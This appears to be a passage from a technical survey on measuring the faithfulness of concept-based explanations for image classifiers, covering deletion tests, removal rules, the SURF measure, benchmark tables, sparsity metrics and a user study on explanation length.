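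| Concept | Amount in this image | Average amount | Weight | Lost by setting to zero | Lost by setting to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy ears | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Whiskers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Replacing removed concepts with zeros makes the ears matter more than the whiskers, while replacing them with averages makes the whiskers matter more than four times as much as the ears. With the areas normalised as before, an explanation that ranks ears first wins under the zero rule, scoring 0.44 against 0.56 for one that ranks whiskers first. Under the average rule, the ears-first explanation scores 0.88 against 0.77 and loses, even though the network and the photograph are the same.

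Both rules are reasonable, but they measure different things. Zeroing compares the photograph with one that has no ears, while averaging compares it with a typical image. If all the images are cats, ears do little to set this one apart, even though they could be the main thing that separates cats from cars.

In a linear model, ranking concepts by amount times weight is optimal when removal sets a concept's amount to zero, and ranking by (amount − average) times weight is optimal when removal sets it to its average. The two rankings are the same in a bottleneck with standardised scores, because the average is zero. In non-negative factorisation, amounts are never negative, so any concept that occurs at all has a positive average and the two formulas differ.

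In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) set out to show that a test can favour explanations that use the same removal rule as the test. They removed pixels from 100 images of handwritten digits, using a 14-layer network. Many explanation methods also work by removing pixels, so the researchers varied the removal rule in both the explanation and the test.

One of their rules replaces missing pixels with zeros. Another uses a stand-in network that they trained to reproduce the original network's predictions from images with missing pixels. They added a third rule only for the test, a new network trained to recognise digits with missing pixels. They tracked the network's error instead of its accuracy, so a higher deletion score is better. The table gives the scores of the explanations that average over pixel combinations as SHAP does.

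| How the explanation removes pixels | Test with zeros | Test with the stand-in network | Test with a network trained on incomplete digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Uniform random values | 5.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Each pixel drawn separately from the data | 5.61 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Pixels copied together from other images | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Stand-in network | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

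Changing only the test's removal rule swapped the best and worst methods. The explanation based on zeros came first in the test with zeros and last in the test with the stand-in network. The explanation based on the stand-in network did the opposite, while the other three kept their order. The effect was weaker when the researchers added pixels instead of deleting them. In that version of the test with zeros, where lower scores were better, the zero-based explanation scored 0.134, slightly worse than the 0.125 for the explanation that copied pixels from other images.

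The digit 4 helps explain the swap. The blank gap at its top distinguishes it from a 9, but the gap's pixels are already zero, so replacing them with zeros changes nothing and the zero-based explanation gives them no credit. In the stand-in network, the gap counts as information that can go missing, and the explanation built on that network highlights it. Concept deletion has the same problem with absent concepts. Their amounts are already zero, the minimum, so the zero rule could never credit a concept such as the rosy breast, whose absence raised the score for the woodpecker.

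Tests on the network trained with incomplete digits ranked the explanations in the same order as tests on the stand-in, even though no explanation used that network. Covert and colleagues attribute this to both networks approximating the same prediction, one made from the available pixels that allows for all plausible values of the missing ones. An explanation can therefore have an advantage under a removal rule without using exactly the same procedure.

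### Inputs unlike any in training

Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on, such as a photograph with a patch blacked out, or activations for a rabbit with a head but no fur. If accuracy then falls, the deleted concept may have mattered, or the later layers may have responded erratically to the unfamiliar input.

A random ranking only partly controls for this. Random deletions also produce strange activations, but a ranking that picks the largest amounts first will usually push the activations further from normal, so it could score well because it causes the most disruption.

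This objection matters less at the penultimate layer, where the remaining computation is a weighted sum that behaves the same way for familiar and unfamiliar activations. But the winner of the deletion test is known in advance at that layer. Although the test could be informative in an early layer, the objection matters a lot there, so the result is harder to trust.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes two well-known attempts to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The older, ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019), deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Images with missing pixels are then no longer unfamiliar, because the network was trained on them.

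ROAR is a good test of which features a task requires but a poor test of what a particular model does, because it tests a new network instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original network recognised cats by their ears alone. After the ears are deleted, a new network can learn to use whiskers and reach the same accuracy, so the ears look unimportant even though the original depended on them. Covert and colleagues likewise point out that testing with a newly trained network measures how much information the pixels contain, not how faithful an explanation is to the original network.

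Retraining can also fail because the shape of the deleted region reveals the image's class. If an explanation marks every pixel of a cat for deletion, the hole is shaped like a cat, and a new network can learn to recognise it. ROAD, a later test, keeps the original network and fills the gap by imputation, estimating the missing values from the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline harder to detect.

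Filling gaps with plausible values can restore the information the test was meant to remove. Ears and whiskers usually occur together, so if the whiskers are still visible, a good estimate of the missing part would put the ears back. Covert and colleagues saw something like this with the stand-in network. Removing one pixel at a time had a negligible effect, probably because neighbouring pixels carried the same information, and the resulting explanations were mostly noise.

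D'Amicantonio and Bondarev use a generator to produce the altered input and pay close attention to controls. They study detectors that score how abnormal each moment of a surveillance video looks. A network first describes the video as a graph that links agents to actions and actions to outcomes, such as police officers to an arrest and the arrest to a person under restraint. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then rebuilds the detector's input features, first from the full graph and then from a graph with some nodes missing.

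They measured the damage in points of AUC, where 100 means the detector ranks every abnormal frame above every normal one and 50 is chance. In the main experiment, with six detectors and real crime footage, rebuilding from the full graph changed the AUC by at most 0.3 points. Removing the chains that lead to outcomes lowered it by 4.2 to 6.8 points, while removing the same number of random nodes changed it by −1.1 to +1.5 points.

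The random removals changed the features at least as much as removing the outcome chains did. The median squared change across all videos was 0.020 for the random removals and 0.009 for the outcome chains, and the two were nearly equal on abnormal videos. This is good evidence that the detectors responded to which nodes were missing rather than to the size of the disturbance. Concept deletion tests would benefit from the same control.

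However, the result depended heavily on how the researchers trained the removal tool. They had trained its graph encoder to give a very different code when outcome chains are missing. Without that objective, removing outcome chains and removing random nodes had similar, small effects. When they added a comparable objective to the diffusion model, random removals became very damaging, lowering one detector's score by 42 points. The graphs were also somewhat arbitrary, since different AI models describing the same video agreed little on how its events were connected. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev themselves say that the change in score shouldn't be read as the removal of a concept.

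An easier response is to repeat the test with different replacements and report each result. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* for ConceptTime, a bottleneck model for recordings such as brain signals. ConceptTime cuts a recording into segments and gives each one a set of concept shares that add up to 1, so the shares for a real segment can never all be zero. They tried replacing the shares with zeros, with equal shares for every concept, and with the average shares at that position in the training data.

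On recordings of epileptic seizures, the paper compares a ranking based on how closely each segment matches a known concept with GradientSHAP, which uses the classifier's gradients. With equal shares as the replacement, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.751 for the matching score, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for a random order. Both methods also beat the random order with average shares, though the paper gives no figures for that rule, and the margins with equal shares are small.

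The matching score did surprisingly well, given that it is computed without the classifier. Segments that closely match one concept may also have the most uneven shares, in which case replacing those shares with equal ones would change the input the most. Comparing deletions that change the input by equal amounts, as D'Amicantonio and Bondarev did, would help to separate a segment's importance from how much its deletion changes the input. Reporting results for several removal rules isn't enough by itself, since all of them might change the same segments most.

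### Training an explanation to score well

If the deletion area is a good measure of faithfulness, it makes sense to optimise it directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this for pixels with a method called Ra-NEM. The overall score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Insertion starts from a blanked or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, and a larger area is better.

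Ra-NEM leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to rank an image's pixels. At each training step it picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. It then adjusts the ranking so that the classifier gives a higher probability to its original prediction. Since k varies, the ranking has to work for selections of every size.

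A single ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of k + 1 features always contains the best set of k. Sums satisfy this condition, as in the cat example, where the best single concept is ears and the best pair is ears and whiskers. Other models may not. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 60% from the ears alone and 90% from whiskers and fur together, with lower probabilities for every other single concept and every other pair, respectively. The best pair then leaves out the best single concept, so no ranking can be best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that the method is still sensible without it.

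Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three and fifth on the other, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Ra-NEM can lose to RISE because it predicts a ranking in one pass, whereas RISE tests many masked versions of each new image.

Møller and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the removal rule by recalculating the scores on one classifier with the same rule for deletion and insertion.

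| Replacement for removed pixels | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred copy | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, with none of the reversals that Covert and colleagues found. But Ra-NEM had trained on all three removal rules, so its advantage shows only that the training worked and carried over to new images. The ranking could still change under a rule Ra-NEM hadn't trained on, such as filling gaps from the surrounding pixels.

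Another test measured how much of an image has to be deleted before the label changes. On ResNet-50 the figure was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE, but this test also replaced pixels with zeros. The researchers also compared Ra-NEM's rankings before and after randomising the classifier's weights. The rankings had almost nothing in common, as they should if the explanation depends on the classifier. But this check is easy for Ra-NEM to pass, because its second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, so randomising the weights scrambles both the activations and the ranking.

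A high score from such a method means that its ranking predicts how the classifier responds to particular edits. This is useful to anyone who cares about those edits, and it provides a benchmark for other methods. The score is weaker evidence about how the classifier treats ordinary images, because training could have found sets of pixels that raise the class probability only when the rest of the image is blank or blurred. A simple way to check would be to keep one removal rule out of training and use it only for the final test.

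## The SURF study, which asks whether an explanation reproduces the model's output

A deletion score measures how a model responds to altered inputs. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja leave the input unchanged and test whether the model's output can be calculated from the explanation. If an explanation of a cat photograph lists pointy ears at 2.0 and whiskers at 1.2, these add up to a class score of 3.2. If the model's actual score was 4.0, the explanation missed 0.8 of it. Kumar and Ahuja based a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) on this idea and used it to grade seven concept extraction methods.

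### A new measure with every method

Most of those methods had their own measure of faithfulness, and nobody had compared the measures. MCD lets one concept cover several directions in activation space, and HU-MCD is a version that finds concepts with an image segmentation model. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix. C-SHAP (ConceptSHAP) looks for concepts that preserve enough information to recover the model's predictions.

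| Method | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Painted the concept's pixels grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Filled in the concept's pixels by inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masked the pixels so that the network ignores them | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Painted the concept's pixels grey | Number of classes that lost over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Set the weights tied to the concept to zero | Accuracy |
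| CRAFT | Set the concept's amount to zero | Class score |
| ICE | Rebuilt the activations from the concepts | Error in the correct class's score, and agreement on the top class |
| C-SHAP | Trained a small network to rebuild the activations | Accuracy relative to the original model |

All the tests from ACE to CRAFT are deletion tests. Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests on principle, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the altered inputs may be unlike any real ones. The ICE and C-SHAP measures run the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network without deleting anything and compare the result with the real output, which is closer to what Kumar and Ahuja want.

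### From the explanation back to the output

Kumar and Ahuja define the faithfulness error of an explanation as the total, over possible images X, of

d(φ(X), s(E(X)))

where φ(X) is the model's output and E(X) is the explanation. The surrogate s turns the explanation back into an output, and d measures how far that output is from the real one. In practice, they average the error over a set of test images.

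The definition leaves s and d open, so the SURF study adds three requirements. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the mental arithmetic a reader must do. If it takes a neural network to get from the explanation to the output, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its prediction. The surrogate should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances, since otherwise wrong importances would go unnoticed. Finally, the error should cover every class, not just the predicted one. According to the study, the ICE and C-SHAP measures meet none of these requirements.

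SURF's surrogate computes the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where zᵢₖ is how strongly the image shows the k-th concept on that class's list and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. This is the same sum as in a linear bottleneck. SURF applies only to a network's final layer, which also computes each class score as a weighted sum, so an explanation of this form can in principle be exact.

The first of SURF's two error measures is the average absolute difference between the model's class scores and the rebuilt scores, over all classes. The second converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move between classes to match the model.

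Suppose the ears and whiskers in the earlier cat photograph give a score of 3.2 for "cat", and separate lists of concepts give 1.2 for "fox" and 1.0 for "car".

| Class | Model's score | Rebuilt score | Model's probability | Rebuilt probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 3.2 | 72% | 80% |
| Fox | 3.0 | 1.2 | 27% | 11% |
| Car | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1% | 9% |

The score error is (0.8 + 1.8 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 1.2, and the probability error is (0.08 + 0.16 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.16. The rebuilt scores still put "cat" first, so comparing only the top class would show no error, even though the explanation does not reflect how close the model came to answering "fox".

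The two errors are sensitive to different faults. Adding 5 to all three rebuilt scores wouldn't change the probabilities, so only the score error would show it. With a hundred classes, a large mistake in the predicted class's score barely changes the average over all classes, but it has a big effect on the probabilities.

Both errors depend on the size of the importances as well as their proportions. Suppose another explanation gets the proportions right but reports every contribution at a tenth of its true size. Its rebuilt scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 39%, 35% and 26%. The probability error is 0.33, twice that of the explanation that got "fox" and "car" badly wrong. This penalty is fair if the importances are meant to be contributions to the class score, but less fair if they are meant only to show which concepts matter most, as in many explanations.

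### The check with random explanations

No one has a set of explanations with known faithfulness on which to test a measure, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in about 100 categories.

Their perfect explanation was the network's own final layer, which has a weight vector for each class, with one weight per activation. The researchers treated the vector's direction as the class's only concept and its length as the concept's importance. For the second explanation they kept the directions but drew the importances at random, and for the third they drew both at random. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation no error, the second some error, and the third more. The table shows how often the rebuilt output had the same top class as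 the model, followed by the probability error.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| C-SHAP, original training | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| C-SHAP, trained on class scores | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |

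ICE's measure gave an explanation with random importances a perfect score because its reconstruction doesn't use the importances. Only SURF ranked the three explanations in the expected order.

The C-SHAP measure did best on the random concepts. Its small network has about a million learned parameters, evidently enough to recover the prediction from random directions, much as bottlenecks built from random directions can classify well. More surprisingly, the network matched only 9% of the model's predictions when given the perfect concepts. Multiplying each of these concepts by a constant gives the model's class scores, so the network was probably badly trained. The result is good evidence that a flexible surrogate can make a bad explanation score well, but weaker evidence about how a well-trained C-SHAP surrogate would behave.

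In the SURF study's test with random importances, the top class stayed the same for 97.5% of images, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. Kumar and Ahuja rightly take this as a warning against relying on the top class alone, but much of the rise probably comes from scale. They drew the random importances from between 0 and 1, and the rebuilt score of the correct class was off by 83% of its true value on average. Most scores must have shrunk to a fraction of their real size, which flattens the probabilities, as in the example with the tenths.

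A completely random explanation had a probability error of 0.883, hardly worse than 0.862, although it matched the top class only 1.3% of the time. The score error separated the two slightly better, at 2.70 and 3.17. Shuffling the real importances among the classes would have been a more informative test, because it keeps their overall scale and changes only which concept each one belongs to.

Kumar and Ahuja didn't include deletion scores in the check, so it gives no evidence against them. The check also couldn't have tested a ranking, because with one concept per class there is only one order in which to delete, whatever the importances are. With several concepts per class, a deletion score would probably detect random importances, since a random order raised the cat's deletion area from 0.26 to 0.50. It wouldn't detect importances that were all too small by the same factor, because the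 order would stay the same.

The perfect explanation shows that faithfulness alone can be of little use. It explains "cat" by a single direction that means roughly "cat", which reproduces the model's output without error but gives the reader no information. A linear bottleneck, with its class constants included, would also get a perfect score under SURF, even if its concepts were badly named. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF needs to be paired with a test of whether people can interpret the explanation.

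### What the seven methods scored

In the benchmark, each method found five concepts per class. The table gives the results on the Caltech-101 photographs. The last column is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rebuilt output ranks all the classes in the same order as the model and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The bottom row repeats the result for the fully random explanation from the check, which used the same network.

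| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Score error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
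| Fully random explanation | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.000 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Four of the methods would seem nearly perfect if judged only by agreement on the top class.

However, the random row makes the lower half of the table hard to interpret. ICE, CRAFT, C-SHAP and CDISCO all had a larger score error than the random explanation, although ICE matched the model's top class 98.9% of the time. The random concepts produced class scores close to zero, so their error is roughly that of predicting zero for every class. An explanation that contains real information can have a larger error if its scores are at the wrong scale.

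The problem is clearest in CRAFT. Its importances, which are Sobol indices, and its concept amounts can't be negative, so the class score it gets by summing their products can't be negative either, however little the image resembles the class. In the benchmark's second task, a network decides which of several yes-or-no attributes a face has. The answers rebuilt from CRAFT's explanations were right only 19.6% of the time, far below a coin toss. The lack of negative scores may explain this, because most faces lack most of the attributes, and a surrogate that can only answer "yes" would do about that badly.

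MCD did best on that task, with 96.6%, ahead of the sparse autoencoder (81.9%) and ICE (76.1%). The comparison favored MCD because the researchers took its importances directly from the weights of the network's final layer, which puts them on the scale of the class scores. MCD's lead over CRAFT is therefore partly due to the kind of number each method uses as an importance. CRAFT's high error is a good reason not to add up its bars, but it doesn't show that CRAFT ranks the concepts wrongly.

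The same issue affects ICE. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe an ICE explanation as showing three numbers for each concept: its score in the image, its weight for the class, and the product of the two, which is its contribution. They prove that these contributions, plus the class constant, add up exactly to the class score that ICE rebuilds. A reader can add the contributions without rebuilding any activations, which is the kind of arithmetic Kumar and Ahuja ask for. But the benchmark's researchers took ICE's importances from the older sensitivity method used with directions such as "striped". If those importances differ from the displayed weights, the researchers graded ICE on numbers that readers of its explanations wouldn't see.

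Only two methods had results on a third task, estimating a person's age from a photograph. The age rebuilt from the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's own estimate by 3.67 years on average, and the age rebuilt from CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. An error in years is easier to judge than one in class scores, and many readers would probably accept explanations with an average error of 3.67 years as a rough account of what the network computed.

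### Explaining "fox" in a photograph of a cat

Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to concepts specific to one class. All the methods except C-SHAP and the sparse autoencoder find the concepts for "fox" using only images the network classifies as foxes. To rebuild the "fox" score for a photograph of a cat, SURF has to measure the cat against those concepts, which may describe it badly.

Kůr and colleagues prove that if the class score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the activations, then the error in the rebuilt score is at most L times the error in the rebuilt activations, where both are root-mean-square errors over the same images. Concepts that rebuild fox activations well are therefore guaranteed to give an accurate "fox" score for pictures of foxes, but not for pictures of cats.

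Whether this counts against the explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who asks why the model predicted "cat" usually sees only the concepts for "cat", not those for "fox". But someone who asks why the model predicted "cat" and not "fox" needs both, so an inaccurate "fox" score is a real failure. The benchmark would be easier to interpret if it reported the error for the predicted class separately, because that class is only about one in a hundred of those included in the score error.

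Class-specific concepts can't be the only cause, because C-SHAP did no better than random even though all classes share its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja suggest a second cause, that most methods don't search for concepts that reproduce the class scores. MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole score only by including a residual, which collects whatever the named concepts miss. The residual has no meaning to a reader, so it can't be part of the explanation.

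### Deeper layers and later papers

SURF can't test concepts from earlier layers, where a fixed importance per concept no longer determines the output. Kumar and Ahuja leave these layers to future work, though researchers are increasingly interested in them. Kůr and colleagues extend the idea, at least in theory, by adding up the concepts' contributions for a single image, plus a baseline, and comparing the total with the model's real output. They show that the error has two sources: the output reconstructed from the concepts can differ from the real one, and the total can differ from the reconstructed output. The second source disappears at a final linear layer if the reconstruction is linear too. In a deeper layer it can remain, but they derive an upper limit that depends on how sharply the later layers curve. Separating the two sources lets researchers tell whether an explanation failed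 because its concepts omit something or because the model doesn't combine them additively.

Other papers from 2026 still rely on the kinds of test that Kumar and Ahuja criticise. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called LAD. A language model suggests names for a class's concepts, CLIP locates those concepts in the images, and LAD then finds the direction for each name that best rebuilds the network's activations. The researchers compared LAD with older methods on 500 ImageNet classes. Higher is better in every column of the table.

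| Method | Same top class after the rebuild | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The near-perfect agreement doesn't contradict SURF, which also found that ICE and CRAFT usually preserve the top class. Akash and colleagues recognise that the first column no longer separates the methods, so they use insertion and deletion instead. They found that when they let LAD learn the concept amounts instead of fixing them with CLIP, accuracy held up but the deletion score collapsed. This supports the complaint that agreement on the top class misses a lot, but it also suggests that a deletion score can detect some of what it misses.

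LAD's explanations label each concept with its share of the rebuilt activations, which ignores the final layer's weights. A concept that makes up much of the activations but hardly affects the class would therefore get a large share. Checking agreement on the top class can't detect this, because the shares aren't used in the rebuild, but SURF would penalise shares presented as importances.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests that keep or remove the top concepts. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the concepts found in each of several networks. Using only ten concepts that the networks share gave the same prediction as using the full set for 62–88% of images, depending on the network, and removing those ten reduced the agreement to 26–48%. A few concepts therefore determine much of the classifier's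 decision. But the tests compare part of the concept set with all of it, so they don't measure what the whole set misses about the original network.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses the kind of complex surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja oppose, a local XGBoost model that combines many decision trees. It predicts how a concept's score changes when the researchers perturb the image. The surrogate fitted concepts better when a medical segmentation model had outlined them than when a vision-language model had described them in words. A good fit shows that the concept's score responds predictably, but it doesn't make the response easier to understand, because no reader could work through all those trees. The test does cover the step from image to concept, which SURF leaves out.

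*ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, replaces the formula with an automated simulator that predicts the model's output from the explanation. This relaxes SURF's assumption that a reader multiplies and adds, and lets the test cover how well the explanation communicates its concepts.

### MCD against HU-MCD, and the number of concepts

SURF and an earlier deletion test give conflicting results for MCD and HU-MCD. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues developed HU-MCD because people found MCD's concepts hard to understand (*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, 2025). HU-MCD cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, groups segments that produce similar activations, and represents each group by several directions.

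Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50. They masked each image's concepts from most to least important and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels masked. Accuracy fell faster for HU-MCD than for MCD or ACE. In the matching insertion test, HU-MCD did better than MCD or about as well. They took these results as evidence that HU-MCD's importance scores are more faithful.

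In the SURF study, HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both methods find few concepts. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD's probability error is 0.384 and MCD's is 0.426. As the number of concepts grows, MCD becomes more faithful.

The reversal qualifies the earlier result, but the two studies differ too much for it to be a refutation. They used different photographs and classes, and the deletion test removes pixels, which SURF doesn't do. HU-MCD's masks follow the outlines of objects, while MCD's blocky heatmaps come from a coarse grid. A tighter outline can remove a cat's head without also removing the wall behind it, so HU-MCD could win the deletion test through better outlines even if its importances were no better. Running both tests on the same images, over the same range of concept counts, would separate these possibilities.

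People clearly favoured HU-MCD, although the methods' SURF scores differ little. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. They chose correctly 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, where guessing would give 20%. They also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% of MCD's. MCD's concepts for a class often resembled each other, so participants might recognise each one alone but not be able to tell them apart. When HU-MCD and MCD are compared using many concepts, the one that is more faithful by SURF may therefore be the one whose concepts people confuse.

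Kumar and Ahuja also propose using SURF to choose how many concepts to extract. Earlier papers had set the number more or less arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT and ACE. As concepts were added, the errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily and then levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja regard the start of the plateau as a natural place to stop. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP and ICE improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors, which could happen if each added concept contributes a term of the wrong size.

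Concept counts are not directly comparable across methods. An ICE concept is one direction, while an MCD concept can span several, so five MCD concepts can hold much more information than five from ICE. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a reason for MCD's better faithfulness at the same count. A plateau at a certain number of MCD concepts may also involve many more directions than concepts, and the reader would have to make sense of them all.

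## Counting the concepts in an explanation

A longer list of concepts can make an explanation more faithful, as it did for MCD in the SURF study, but it also gives the reader more to check. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show an explanation of the prediction "bedroom" that uses 37 concepts, starting with a bed at +4.2 and a coffee table at −1.5 and ending with a flower at −0.1. They ran an experiment to find out how many concepts people can handle.

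### How many concepts people can use

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most knew little about machine learning. They looked at photographs of places and ticked the concepts they could see from a list. The screen showed a score for each of four possible labels and updated the scores with every tick. Participants then guessed which label the model had chosen.

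Groups of 25 people worked with 8 or 16 concepts, and a group of 50 worked with 32. Another 25 saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts. In the table, a label counts as correct for the concept groups if the participant's ticks gave the model's label the highest score.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
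| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time and missed more of the concepts when the lists were longer, but their accuracy hardly changed. They did as well with eight concepts as with 32, and took less than 40% of the time. They did slightly better with concept explanations than with example images, but the difference is too small to mean much with groups of this size. The test also favored concept explanations, because the researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the model's label.

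This part of the experiment doesn't show a sharp limit at 32 concepts, because nobody worked with more than 32 and accuracy hadn't started to fall. The paper's upper limit of 32 comes mainly from a second task, in which participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's prediction and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% chose 4, the shortest option. Most people therefore wanted more than the "handful" in Panousis and Marcos's summary of this study.

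These preferences depend on what the extra concepts offer. One participant chose 16 concepts because longer explanations were only slightly more accurate, and might have accepted more if accuracy had risen further. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model may tolerate more concepts than the general public.

Several later papers assume a limit without testing where it lies. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) chose five concepts per class as their standard so that users could easily inspect them all, but 88% of Ramaswamy's participants preferred eight or more. Bhusal and colleagues treat sparser explanations as easier to understand, but list the lack of a user study among FACE's limitations. Ramaswamy's experiment supports the general view that shorter lists are easier to use, but not any particular number. The Clarity study tested a separate question, whether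 people trust sparser explanations more.

### Several meanings of sparsity

The contributions in the earlier cat example were 2.0 for pointy ears, 1.2 for whiskers, 0.5 for fur, 0.2 for a long tail and 0.1 for a sofa. Four common measures of sparsity give very different results for this explanation.

| Measure | What it measures | Result for the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inactive concepts | Concepts with a score of zero in the image, as a share of all concepts | 0% |
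| Number of effective concepts (NEC) | Non-zero weights per class, averaged over the classes | 5 for the class "cat" |
| Concepts for 90% of the score | How many of the largest contributions add up to 90% of the class score | 3 |
| Gini index | How unequal the importances are, from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one dominates) | 0.48 |

NEC comes from Srivastava and colleagues. With C classes, and Wᵢⱼ for the weight that links concept j to class i, it is

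NEC = (1/C) × (number of weights Wᵢⱼ that are not zero)

NEC counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 2, so the sofa counts as much as the ears. It also describes the model rather than one image.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) counts the concepts needed to reach 90% of the class score in each image and averages the counts over the dataset. For the cat, 90% of the score is 3.6. The ears and whiskers reach 3.2, and the fur brings the total to 3.7, so the count is three concepts. This measure is closer to what a reader sees, but it is harder to interpret when some contributions are negative. With contributions of 3, 2 and −1, the first two add up to 5, which is more than the full score of 4.

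For the Gini index, which Bhusal and colleagues use, one sorts the n importances from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n

For the cat, the Gini index is 2 × 16.8 / (5 × 4.0) − 6/5 = 0.48, which equals the gap between the cat's two deletion curves, 0.74 − 0.26. When a class score is a sum of non-negative contributions and deletion sets them to zero, the Gini index always equals the gap between deleting the smallest contributions first and deleting the largest first. In such a model, a good Gini index therefore adds no evidence to a good deletion score.

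FACE's results show a similar pattern. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the Gini index was 0.895 for FACE, 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.537 for ICE, the same order as their deletion scores. Bhusal and colleagues computed the Gini index from Sobol indices and the deletion score from accuracy, so the two may not always agree.

Adding useless concepts can also improve some of these measures. If the cat's model had 95 more concepts that were inactive in this photograph, the share of inactive concepts would rise from 0% to 95% and the Gini index from 0.48 to 0.97. The reader would still need three concepts to reach 90% of the score. Bhusal and colleagues found that the Gini index rose as they extracted more concepts, up to 50 per class, and inferred that the concepts became more selective. Part of the rise could come from the added concepts having little importance.

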